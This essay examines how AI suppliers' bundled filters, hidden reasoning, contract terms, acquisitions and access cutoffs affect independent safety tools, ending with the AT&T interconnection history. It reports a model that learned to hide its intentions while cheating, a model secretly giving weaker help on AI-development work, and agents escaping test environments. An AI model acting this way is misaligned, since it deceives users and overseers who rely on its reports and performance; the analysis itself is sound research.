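### Filters that come switched on

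A supplier can bundle its own safety tool with the model. In 2025, Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI's models on Azure described filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm that were on by default. Customers needed Microsoft's approval to turn them off completely.

Deployers could still add another company's filter, but they had less reason to pay for one. Suppose the best independent filter costs 3 to run, and a deployer values it at 10 and the built-in filter at 8. The deployer will pay at most 2 for the improvement, so the independent filter's maker can't sell it at a profit. A small company that loses enough customers this way can no longer cover its fixed costs, as in Whinston's theory of tying.

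Bundling can still make users safer, because many deployers would otherwise install nothing. Suppose 40% of deployers would buy an independent filter that catches 95% of dangerous requests, and the rest would use none. If all deployers handle the same amount of traffic, the filters catch 38% of dangerous requests overall. If the supplier then turns on a built-in filter that catches 80%, and all but 5% of deployers use it instead of the independent one, the total rises to about 81%. In this example, bundling would lower the total only if the built-in filter caught less than 35%.

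If nearly all deployers relied on the supplier's built-in filter, they would share the same blind spots, so a jailbreak that beats the filter would work almost everywhere. Independent makers would also lose the income that pays for finding new attacks. A supplier can avoid some of this by leaving its filter on and making it easy for deployers to add another.

Some large suppliers sell or give away tools that work with their competitors' models. Since 2024, Amazon has let customers use Bedrock's filters on text from models hosted elsewhere. Nvidia publishes the code of NeMo Guardrails, which developers can use with many models, and Meta has published the weights of its Llama Guard filters. These tools give deployers more choice, but small companies can find a large firm's free product as hard to compete with as a bundled one.

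### Signals that suppliers withhold

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original text. Its stated reasons included competitive advantage and wanting to monitor the original reasoning itself. Anthropic began returning summaries with its Claude 4 models in May 2025, and invited developers who needed the full text to contact its sales team. Neither OpenAI's reasoning models of that period nor Anthropic's API returned log-probabilities.

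The fear of copying is reasonable, because a competitor can train its own model on another model's reasoning and gain some of that model's ability far more cheaply than by starting from scratch. There is also a safety argument for hiding the reasoning. If customers can read it, the developer is under pressure to train the model to make it presentable. Baker and colleagues found that a model penalised for bad thoughts could learn to hide its intentions while continuing to cheat.

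But neither argument requires a supplier to withhold the signal from every outside monitor. The supplier could run another company's monitor on its own servers and release only the alarms, keeping the reasoning private. This would take engineering work, and the tool maker would have to trust the supplier somewhat to hand over its software. Anthropic's offer to discuss full access case by case suggests that a general policy of secrecy can have exceptions.

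If a supplier hides its model's reasoning from competitors but lets its own commercial monitor read it, that monitor gains an advantage over rival tools, even if the supplier hid the reasoning only to prevent copying. Hiding the reasoning gives the supplier no such advantage if the team that builds its monitor can't see it either.

Access to action logs depends on where the agent runs. A deployer that runs an agent on its own machines can record every action and send the log to any monitor it chooses. If the agent runs on the supplier's platform, the supplier decides what to record and who may read it. Open-weight models give tool makers the probabilities and the reasoning, but not the action log, which comes from the software around the model.

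### Terms against competing products

Contracts can restrict tool makers even when they have good technical access. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing AI models. An exception allowed customers to build classifiers, which sort text into categories, as long as they did not distribute or sell them. Many safety filters are classifiers. A company could therefore train a filter on GPT's replies for its own use, but selling that filter would have risked breaking the terms if OpenAI considered it a competitor to its own moderation tool.

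Anthropic's terms for Claude on Bedrock, described earlier, forbid customers from building a competing product. Such a ban covers more products whenever the supplier starts selling something new. An automated testing tool might not compete with a supplier that sells only a model, but it does once the supplier sells a testing tool too.

These clauses matter most to companies that train tools on a model's output. A test suite that sends prompts and scores the replies usually doesn't need to train on them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is publicly known to have enforced the clauses against a maker of safety tools. But a small company may decide not to build a product that would put its access to a model at risk, and nobody outside the company would notice.

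### OpenAI and Promptfoo

An AI supplier can gain control of a safety tool by buying its maker, without imposing any new restriction. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was acquiring Promptfoo, whose software tests AI applications for security weaknesses. Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded the company in 2024. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026), Promptfoo began as an open-source framework for testing prompts and later added a commercial platform. Its tests cover prompt injection, jailbreaks, leaks of private data and agents' unsafe use of other software.

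Promptfoo was small but widely used. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* reports that it had raised more than $23 million and was reportedly valued at $86 million after a July 2025 funding round. The acquisition price is not public. OpenAI said that more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 trusted Promptfoo's tools.

OpenAI plans to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents. Frontier's standard features will include automated attacks on a customer's agents, known as red-teaming, and records of tests and changes. OpenAI also promised to continue the open-source project, but in the announcement it did not promise to keep supporting other developers' models, or to support them as well as it supports its own.

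Promptfoo still works with many suppliers besides OpenAI, including Anthropic, Google, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock, according to Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition*. Sacra sees the main risk in procurement, because companies that use several models may doubt that a tester owned by OpenAI will treat all of those models equally.

OpenAI could favour itself without removing support for anyone. It could add tests for its own new features first, or spend less effort on finding attacks that make its own models look bad. The open-source licence limits this risk, since anyone may copy the code and develop it separately. But a tool for finding weaknesses needs a steady supply of new attacks, and a group that copied the code would have to pay people to find them. OpenAI also has a good reason to keep the tests strong, because its customers will blame it if an agent on Frontier leaks their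 data.

Webster said that joining OpenAI would speed up the team's work. This is plausible, because a large developer can offer money, computing power and early knowledge of new models. But small companies can get at least the money from buyers that don't sell a leading model. In 2025, the security firm Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, and Zscaler, another security firm, bought SPLX. Sacra thinks both are neutral alternatives that may draw customers away from Promptfoo. Their new owners sell other security products, which creates other conflicts of interest, but they have less reason to make one developer's model look safe.

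### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face involves a much larger part of the evaluation system. The platform hosts open models, benchmark evaluations and datasets for testing (Fortune, 2026). Nvidia says it hosts more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, used by over 18 million people. From 2023 to 2025, Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scored thousands of open models on the same tests. Researchers also publish their own safety benchmarks and rankings there.

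Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. That is roughly 86 times Hugging Face's recent annualised revenue of about $150 million, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia closes in on $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition* (2026). Hugging Face had reportedly turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia less than a year earlier. Its shareholders already included Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Intel and others, so it did not rely on a single technology company for backing.

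Fortune links the deal to Nvidia's chip business, which is under pressure as Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic develop their own chips. People who download an open model need hardware to run it, so Nvidia can profit from the success of almost any open model, including those that compete with its own Nemotron family. It therefore has little reason to drive other model makers off the site, but more reason to favour models and software that run best on its chips.

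Nvidia promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder. Developers will be able to choose their own models, software, clouds and chips, and will not have to use Nvidia's hardware to build on the platform or deploy through it. Nvidia also said it could help improve safety and model evaluation.

The announcement gives no end date for these promises and no means of enforcing them. It also does not cover search results, recommendations or leaderboards, which matter on a site with 3 million models because nobody can browse them all. Nvidia could keep a competitor's model available but show it on the tenth page of search results. EconoTimes' later *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) goes somewhat further, describing a platform that would remain independent and not prioritise Nvidia's hardware over competing chips. Under those terms, Nvidia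 could still favour its own models in a safety ranking.

Control of the site would also let Nvidia see which models and datasets are gaining users before the wider industry notices, Naveen Chhabra, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told SiliconANGLE. Private test questions are more sensitive for evaluators because they lose their value once a developer can train on them. Nvidia develops models, and it did not promise in its announcement to keep its model teams away from evaluators' private files.

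Hugging Face may also become an evaluator, since Anthropic has mentioned early talks with it. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so after the purchase, an Anthropic shareholder would own one of Anthropic's evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions bar developers from owning their evaluators, which would rule out Hugging Face as an independent evaluator of Nemotron. The conditions are less clear about an evaluator whose parent company holds shares in the developer.

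### What the regulators are asking

The US Justice Department is looking into Nvidia's Hugging Face deal. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, writes that officials want to know whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether it could use Hugging Face to hurt rivals. CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry, according to *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (EconoTimes, 2026). The department was already investigating Nvidia's chip sales, deals and stakes in other firms.

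In Europe, the first difficulty is whether the European Commission has jurisdiction. It normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the firms each have more than €250 million in EU-wide turnover, and Hugging Face earns less than that worldwide (Bologa, 2026, in *AI Antitrust*). Bologa reports that European regulators are scrutinising Nvidia's pledge, but describes no formal review. Ten civil society organisations have asked the competition authorities to investigate.

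National authorities can sometimes bring a smaller deal to the Commission. Italy did so in 2024, when Nvidia was buying Run:ai, a start-up whose software divides computing work among chips. The Commission approved the purchase without conditions, a decision the Open Markets Institute criticised in *European Commission will rue decision not to fully investigate NVIDIA's acquisition*. Nvidia nevertheless challenged the Commission's right to review the purchase, and MLex reports that the EU's General Court heard the case in March. The ruling, due in December 2026, could make it easier or harder for the Commission to review the Hugging Face deal.

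Nvidia's earlier attempt to buy the chip designer Arm for $40 billion collapsed in 2022 after American and European regulators objected (The Next Web, 2026). Nvidia still expects to complete the Hugging Face purchase in the first half of 2027.

The questions reported so far concern chips, distribution and competitors, not safety benchmarks or evaluators' data. A condition that protected rival chipmakers could leave those benchmarks and data under Nvidia's control. A regulator that cared about evaluation would have to ask for separate protection, such as published rules for rankings and a barrier between Nvidia's model teams and private test sets.

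### Scale AI's customers leave

In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, whose main business was supplying AI training data written or labelled by people. Scale also ranked models using private test questions. Its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its AI work.

Customers withdrew from Scale before Meta, its new shareholder, was known to have shut anyone out. Developers feared that Meta would learn about their research from the data they ordered. Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, had intended to spend about $200 million with it that year but now planned to cut ties. Scale's revenue in 2024 was $870 million. OpenAI also stopped working with Scale, though it said it had begun reducing that work before the deal. Scale said that it would protect customers' information and remain independent. A month later it cut about 14% of its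 staff, partly because it had expanded too quickly.

When a company buys a supplier, customers' fear of relying on a competitor can restrain the buyer, much as it encouraged AT&T to split off its equipment business. If OpenAI expects that companies using Claude or Gemini would otherwise abandon Promptfoo, it has a reason to treat those models fairly and to prove it. But this restraint doesn't protect an independent supplier from the harm of losing customers. When Google leaves Scale, Scale loses income and experience with Google's models, and may become less useful to its other customers.

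Training-data suppliers are an imperfect comparison for Promptfoo, because a company that orders training data reveals to the supplier what it is trying to teach its next model, whereas Promptfoo's customers can run the open-source tests on their own machines. Hugging Face is harder to leave than Promptfoo or a data supplier because its value comes from having so many models, datasets and users in one place. A laboratory that moved its benchmark elsewhere would lose much of its audience.

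### Measuring the harm

No known published study has measured whether bundling, withheld signals, contract terms or acquisitions have made independent safety tools worse. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI came closest. They measured how much less effective a monitor can be without access to a model's reasoning, but they built both the model and the monitor and did not test a competing product.

Promptfoo is an unusually good test case because its older versions are public. Researchers could run a version from before March 2026 and a current one against the same unchanged models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, then compare how many known weaknesses each version finds. If the newer version improved much more for other developers' models than for OpenAI's, that might mean OpenAI was testing its own models less thoroughly. The opposite pattern might mean it was neglecting competitors' customers.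 Either result could also have an innocent cause, such as one developer fixing its weaknesses faster, so the researchers would need to plant some weaknesses themselves.

On Hugging Face, they could record where competing models and safety benchmarks appear in search results, then repeat the searches after the sale. They would have to start before the deal closes because Nvidia has not promised to publish the site's earlier rankings.

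## Companies that build on another firm's model

Deployers see faults that evaluators can miss, because a deployer's customers use a model far more than any test does. If a model makes a certain mistake once in 100,000 requests, an evaluator who runs it 3,000 times has about a 3% chance of seeing the mistake. A programming tool that sends a million requests a month will encounter it about ten times a month. The deployer can report the fault, compare the model with others on the same work, and switch suppliers if the current one doesn't fix it.

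But the deployer has to notice the mistake first, and it may keep quiet to protect its own reputation or its relationship with the supplier. It also cares most about faults that annoy paying customers, so a coding company is unlikely to find out whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

A company's threat to leave its model provider is effective only if it can switch to another. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic (40%), OpenAI (27%) and Google (21%) together held 88% of the business market for models at the end of 2025. All three forbid customers from using their services to develop competing models. Anthropic also has a wider ban on competing products, which Brookings warns it could apply to any coding, legal or financial tool that overlaps with its own.

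Brookings still doubts that a refusal would put a deployer out of business, because in early 2026 the three big suppliers had models of similar quality for programming, and open Chinese models were a cheaper fallback. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, are less confident. They report that nine in ten start-ups in one 2025 intake at the incubator Y Combinator were built around AI, and nearly all depended on the three big suppliers.

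### Four disputes over access

In early June 2025, Anthropic cut off nearly all the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet capacity that Windsurf, a programming tool, bought from it. *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (Cognition, 2025), which gives Windsurf's account, says that Windsurf got less than a week's notice and had always been willing to pay. Other hosts could supply some capacity, but not enough. Windsurf stopped offering the models to free users unless they connected their own Anthropic accounts, and it cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter.

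Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Kaplan thought it would be "odd" for Anthropic to supply OpenAI with Claude, and added that computing power was also short. The takeover fell through, Windsurf's leaders went to Google, and Cognition, another maker of coding software, took over the rest of the company. By 16 July, paying users could again use a Claude model through Windsurf without an Anthropic account. The shortage could have eased in six weeks, but the timing fits Kaplan's main reason better.

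On 1 August 2025, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms by using Claude Code. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems to "benchmark progress and improve safety" was standard in the industry (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on programming, creative writing and dangerous requests, including some about self-harm and child sexual abuse.

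Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluation. Crouse understood this to include OpenAI, but The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that Anthropic did not make that clear. The exemption is hard to apply because the same test can serve both safety evaluation and product development. If Claude refuses 95% of requests about self-harm and an early version of GPT-5 refuses 90%, OpenAI learns about Claude's safety and where its own product needs work. Anthropic decides which purpose counts. This matters because rival developers are among the few organisations with the skill and motive to look hard for Claude's faults.

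The next dispute, in January 2026, was about price. Anthropic charges API customers for each token, but subscribers pay a flat fee of up to $200 a month, which covers heavy use of Claude Code. OpenCode, an open-source competitor to Claude Code, gave its users the subscription rate by sending requests that falsely identified it as Anthropic's own tool. Anthropic blocked it. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar told users that unofficial tools caused bugs and unusual traffic that the company could not diagnose. Shihipar admitted that the new safeguards had banned some users by mistake.

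Critics thought the real reason was cost. One estimated that a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 worth of tokens at API prices. A competing tool that pays those prices and charges $200 a month would lose more than $800 on such a user. Economists call it a margin squeeze when a supplier prices an input so close to its own finished product that an equally efficient competitor can't make a profit. The squeeze is much weaker if most subscribers use little. If one in ten uses $1,000 worth of tokens and the rest use $100 worth, the average is $190, which a $200 plan just covers.

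OpenCode quickly launched its own $200 plan, reportedly using API access, and arranged for OpenAI's subscribers to use their plans in its tool. In May, Anthropic let subscribers use outside tools again, but with a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Axios attributes the limits to the cost of agents, which can send thousands of requests where a person sends dozens or hundreds. That cost is enough to explain the block, but the separate credit still puts outside tools on different terms from Claude Code.

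OpenAI has also cut off a deployer. In August 2026, SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a programming tool whose users can choose among models from several developers. On 28 August, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that OpenAI would stop supplying its models to Cursor, with a proposed cut-off date of 12 November, and would not provide its next model, Astra. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership.

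OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to respect its terms. It claimed that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Elon Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated its terms of service. SpaceX now owns both Twitter and xAI. OpenAI gave Cursor about eleven weeks' notice that it would stop supplying models, the longest the contract allowed. Cursor had another model to offer, since it had released Grok 4.5 with SpaceX's AI division in July. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) notes that European rules on switching cloud providers would not help, because they protect customers who leave a supplier, not those a supplier drops.

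### Rival developers lose access more than rival applications

Neither side disputes that the suppliers cut off access in these cases, but the suppliers' motives are less certain. Brookings suspects that Anthropic dropped Windsurf to help Claude Code, which Anthropic was just starting to promote. Anthropic would have had an incentive to exclude a competing application, but later events don't fit that explanation well. Windsurf got Claude back while it was still competing with Claude Code, and Cursor, a larger competitor, continued to offer Claude.

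Windsurf and Cursor each lost a model supplier when one of that supplier's rivals bought them or seemed about to. In January 2026, Anthropic stopped xAI's staff from using Claude through Cursor. According to a memo from an xAI co-founder, Cursor called this a new Anthropic policy towards "all its major competitors". These cases are stronger evidence that developers keep their models from rival developers than that they try to eliminate independent applications. OpenAI's complaint about broken contracts may be sincere, but OpenAI also competes with SpaceX, and outsiders can't separate the two motives.

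Anthropic and OpenAI, which own no cloud, refused to supply firms that were joining a larger group, whereas the usual worry is that the integrated firm will refuse to deal with its rivals. Cursor's users could give several models the same task in the same tool and compare the results. If OpenAI withholds its new models, those users can try them only in other software, where a difference in results may come from the tool. A takeover can therefore reduce the opportunities to compare models even if the new owner is willing to keep selling all of them.

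None of the suppliers cited a deployer's safety complaint as a reason for cutting off its access. A deployer could still conclude from these cases that annoying its supplier is risky.

### A model for selected customers

Suppliers also restrict access to models they consider dangerous. In a tiered release, they offer a more capable model only to selected customers. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through the programme described in its *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave the model to companies and nonprofits that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws in that software before criminals had similar tools. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use.

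Besanson measures this kind of restriction with two numbers. The capability gap, τ, compares the restricted model with the best one on general sale:

τ = (score of the restricted model − score of the public model) / score of the restricted model

If the restricted model scores 80 on a test and the public one scores 56, the gap τ is 24/80 = 0.3. κ is the share of paying customers who cannot use the restricted model. A supplier can gain more over competitors who depend on it when the gap is larger and when it excludes more customers. Besanson treats τκ above 0.2 as a warning sign if the supplier is not open about the restriction. For cybersecurity, the paper puts τ at 0.25 to 0.40 and κ at 0.95, so τκ is 0.24 to 0.38.

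The figure of 0.95 does not match its own definition. Besanson reports that Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers, so 0.95 would mean that about 15,000 of them had access. About 50 organisations did, which makes κ roughly 0.9998. The correction hardly changes the product, but it shows that κ barely responds when access expands. When Anthropic admitted another 150 organisations in June, quadrupling the programme, κ fell only to 0.9993. The measure also counts all customers equally, regardless of their importance. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people.

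Besanson also argues that the advantage lasts as long as the supplier withholds the model. This claim is too strong, because another developer can release one that is just as good. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many companies would have such models within six to twelve months.

### Three conditions for a restriction

Besanson would presume that a restriction is a genuine safety measure if the supplier publishes its reasons in advance, admits everyone with a comparable legitimate need without excluding competitors for commercial reasons, and publishes and regularly reviews the technical conditions for a wider release. Besanson concluded in April that Glasswing met all three conditions, but only the conclusion about published reasons is well supported.

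Anthropic gave its reasons for restricting Mythos Preview on the day it announced the model, with evidence that others could check. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Automated tests had run the faulty line of FFmpeg code five million times without catching the flaw. The maintainers had already fixed both flaws. Simon Willison, a programmer who doesn't work for Anthropic, thought the restriction sounded necessary (Willison (2026), *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

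The list of partners is harder to judge. Besanson counts the inclusion of Google and Microsoft in Anthropic's favour because both compete with it. But of the eleven outside partners Anthropic named at the launch, five (Amazon, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) had invested in Anthropic, agreed to invest or supplied its computing power. The list did not include OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

Anthropic may have had an innocent reason for giving these five companies access, since they make or run much of the software and hardware that other organisations rely on. It also gave access to more than 40 others. To find out whether Anthropic excluded anyone for commercial reasons, an auditor would have to see who applied and why it refused any of them. No small programme could meet Besanson's condition if it is taken literally, since Anthropic itself expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and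 individuals to need such tools.

Anthropic's conditions for wider release were vague. In April, it said it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and that it would try them out on a less capable model. It set no test score or error rate that would count as success. On 2 June it wrote that it had not yet built good enough safeguards and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. A week later it released a model of the same class to the public. The safeguards may have been nearly ready, but a deployer could not have used the published conditions to predict the release or to check whether Anthropic had met them.

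### From 50 partners to open applications

Access widened quickly during 2026.

| Date | Who could use Anthropic's strongest models for security work |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Eleven named partners and more than 40 other organisations |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | Glasswing members, who got Mythos 5; the public got Claude Fable 5, with safeguards |
| 6 October | Security professionals who qualify for one of three levels of access, which include Mythos 5.1 |

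Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic lifted some safeguards for Mythos 5. The safeguards on Fable 5 were meant to stop ordinary users from attacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive areas of biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Early data from Anthropic, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, suggest that more than 95% of sessions never triggered the safeguards.

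Deployers could therefore test most of what the model did, which they could not do in April. The capability gap was close to zero for ordinary work but still large for hacking, so a single figure for τ would be misleading. Deployers without special access also could not tell what the model would do if someone got past the safeguards.

Anthropic and the US government both have a say over who gets access. After the June release, the government used its export-control powers to order a halt to all use of both models, according to Anthropic. By October, however, Anthropic was offering the newer Mythos 5.1 to approved security teams.

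The October programme comes closer to Besanson's condition on partners, because organisations can apply rather than wait to be invited. But Anthropic still chooses among the applicants, and some of them may sell products that compete with Claude Security, its tool for scanning code. In June, that tool ran on models anyone could buy, which counts against the suspicion that Anthropic was saving its best model for its own security business. Glasswing began with companies that defend software rather than people who evaluate models, but in June Anthropic listed safety testers among the groups it planned to admit next.

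### Limits that users could not see

A deployer may not know when a model starts giving it worse answers, though it would know if it lost access. Developers suspected Anthropic of deliberately weakening Claude Opus 4.6, which remains unproven, but Anthropic did disclose that it was secretly limiting Fable 5.

Anthropic disclosed in the system card, the technical document that came with the release, that Fable 5 would give less effective help when a user asked for help with building highly capable AI, such as designing a system for training large models. It would do this without telling the user. According to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic could alter the user's request, adjust the model's internal values as it ran, or use a version with a small amount of extra training. Its stated reason was concern about speeding up AI development as a whole,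 although it was uncertain how serious that risk was.

Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage", and that the company backed down by the next day. Interconnects also criticized Anthropic, but only for the hidden limits. It accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use the cybersecurity and biology filters, which tell users when they have blocked something.

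Hidden limits on a model can make a safety test misleading. Evaluators mainly want to know a few things about a new model, including how much it could speed up AI research. An evaluator who tested Fable 5 through the ordinary API in its first days might have found it poor at designing training systems and concluded that it posed little risk, without knowing that Anthropic had limited its performance on this work. Repeating the test would not have revealed the error, because the same limit would have applied each time. The evaluator would have needed an unrestricted version for comparison.

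The commercial and safety motives are also unusually hard to separate here, because building highly capable AI is what Anthropic's competitors do. A visible refusal would also have slowed those competitors down, but they could have switched to another model, and evaluators could have recorded the restriction.

### Models that never go on sale

A developer can also keep a model entirely to itself. Deployers then can't examine the model, because the developer doesn't sell access to it. An outside evaluator still can if the developer agrees, as METR did with internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

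In Besanson's terms, such a model has an excluded share of 1. Nobody outside the developer can calculate the capability gap unless the developer publishes test results, and there is no partner list to audit. The developer's own product teams could still use the model to improve, for example, a coding tool that competes with Cursor, and Cursor would see only that the rival product was getting better.

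A model that no customer uses can still damage its developer's systems or escape its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Deployers can't report early signs of such behaviour in a model they have never used, so only the developer's staff and any evaluators it has given access can detect them.

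## What telephone open-access rules achieved

AI developers often cite safety or service quality as a reason to restrict outsiders. The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) made the same argument about the US telephone network for decades. Its Bell System ran the long-distance network and most local ones, and its subsidiary Western Electric made almost all the telephones. In response, regulators and courts let customers attach other companies' equipment, separated the network from businesses that competed to use it, and made its owners lease parts of it to competitors.

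### A cup, a cradle and a claim of danger

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear the caller. Its maker began selling it in 1921, and more than 125,000 went into use. But AT&T's terms of service forbade customers to attach anything the telephone company had not supplied, and AT&T warned shops and users that they were breaking the rules. In 1948 the maker complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies.

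The FCC found that the Hush-a-Phone cup caused no damage but could make the caller's voice quieter, by up to 13 decibels, and less distinct. It called this a "public detriment" and upheld the ban on the cup in 1955. An appeals court overturned that decision a year later. Bazelon (1956), in *Hush-a-Phone Corporation v. United States of America*, pointed out that the cup affected only the two people in the conversation, and that callers could lawfully muffle their voices just as much with a cupped hand. The court held that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

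Bazelon also thought the procedure was unfair. AT&T could sell a device until the FCC stopped it, while a competitor had to wait for the FCC's permission. The FCC took more than four years to decide this case after hearing the final arguments.

The next dispute was over the Carterfone, which linked a telephone to a two-way radio. An operator placed the telephone's handset in a cradle, and the device passed sound between the two systems without a wired connection. Thomas Carter's company made about 4,500 Carterfones between 1959 and 1966. AT&T told customers that its terms forbade this device too.

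AT&T argued that it could not be responsible for the telephone system unless it controlled every part. It added that makers of outside equipment would resist improvements to the network that made their products obsolete. According to the economic historian Peter Temin, the FCC had readily accepted such arguments in the 1940s and 1950s. By the late 1960s, the FCC's staff wanted AT&T to explain exactly how the Carterfone would damage the network, not merely how it might inconvenience the people using it.

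AT&T could not show that the Carterfone harmed its telephone network. *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (Johnson, 1968), the FCC's decision, struck down AT&T's ban on connecting outside devices because it covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones. AT&T could still improve its network and revise its technical standards, and owners of outside equipment would then have to adapt it or stop using it. The FCC also let AT&T block devices that did cause harm and set "reasonable standards" for the rest. Because the FCC did not write those standards, AT&T could propose the next set of rules.

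### AT&T's protective device

Under AT&T's new terms, which began to take effect in January 1969, customers could connect their own equipment only through a protective device that they rented from the telephone company. The company also had to supply the part that sent dialling signals. Objectors told the FCC that these terms did not comply with the Carterfone decision, but the agency let them stand.

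Buyers of a device sold by the company Phonetele, for example, had to pay $24 to install the protective connection and $1.80 a month to keep it, or $132 over five years on top of the device's price. A state regulator had decided that the connection was necessary, and Phonetele complained that the regulator had found only a possibility of harm. The Supreme Court of California annulled the decision because the regulator had applied the wrong standard.

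Requiring the protective device raised rivals' costs, in the sense that Salop and Scheffman described, because customers who rented AT&T's own equipment did not need one. This was true even if the telephone companies charged no more for the device than it cost them, as they said. The plaintiff in *Essential Communications Systems Inc v. American Telephone & Telegraph Company* sold the same answering machine as New Jersey Bell, one of AT&T's local companies, and alleged that its customers had to lease an unnecessary protective device to use it. If the machines were identical, they posed the same risk to the network.

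The courts did not always see the device as a pretext. When Phonetele later sued AT&T under antitrust law, a federal trial judge accepted AT&T's defence that regulation justified its conduct. Phonetele challenged that finding in the appeal that Fletcher describes.

The FCC asked the National Academy of Sciences whether connecting customers' own equipment would harm the telephone network. The Academy's panel included executives from AT&T, its research arm Bell Laboratories, and companies such as Xerox that made equipment customers might want to connect. *Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (June 1970) found that AT&T was partly right, because uncontrolled connection would harm the network through dangerous voltages, overly strong signals, poorly balanced lines and faulty dialling signals.

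But the panel also found that engineers could specify these harms clearly enough for anyone with ordinary technical skills to understand and prevent them. Either AT&T's protective devices or a programme of published standards and enforced certification would work. The panel left the choice to the FCC because it depended on economics and the structure of the industry. Although the panel had confirmed that the danger was real, its findings undermined AT&T's case for controlling all equipment.

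### How Part 68 worked

In 1975 the FCC chose certification, under rules known as Part 68. Manufacturers registered each model of equipment by showing that it met the technical limits, and customers could then plug it directly into the network. Unregistered equipment still needed a protective device. The rules defined harm as one of four things, each of which engineers could turn into measurements.

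| Harm under Part 68 | Example of what a laboratory could measure |
|---|---|
| Electrical hazards to telephone workers | Voltage the equipment puts on the line |
| Damage to telephone company equipment | Voltage and current, including after a fault |
| Malfunction of billing equipment | Signals sent as a call is answered, when charging begins |
| Worse service for people not on the call | Signal strength, and the electrical balance between the line's two wires |

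One limit was on signal strength, because a strong signal can leak into other people's calls. Data signals could average no more than −9 decibels relative to one milliwatt (about an eighth of a milliwatt) over any three seconds. A manufacturer, a telephone company and an independent laboratory could all test the same modem and expect the same result, so the manufacturer did not need AT&T's approval and AT&T did not have to trust the manufacturer.

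The limits were based largely on the telephone companies' internal standards, according to the FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68 of the Commission's Rules* (2000). They did not cover sound quality or durability, which the FCC left to customers and consumer law. AT&T could therefore no longer use quality as a reason to exclude a product, as it had with the Hush-A-Phone.

Telephone companies' own equipment had to meet the limits too, although the FCC exempted almost all of what was already in use. The Fourth Circuit upheld the whole scheme in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977). Judge Widener dissented, arguing that telephone companies had connected their own equipment for about a century and that the FCC had no safety reason to start registering it. But if the rules had applied only to outsiders, AT&T would have had a reason to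 press for limits stricter than its own products could meet.

Part 68 also dealt with equipment that turned out to be harmful after registration. A telephone company could disconnect it temporarily, without warning if necessary. The company then had to tell the customer promptly, allow the customer to fix the problem, and explain how to complain to the FCC, so the company's judgement was not final.

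### What happened to the network

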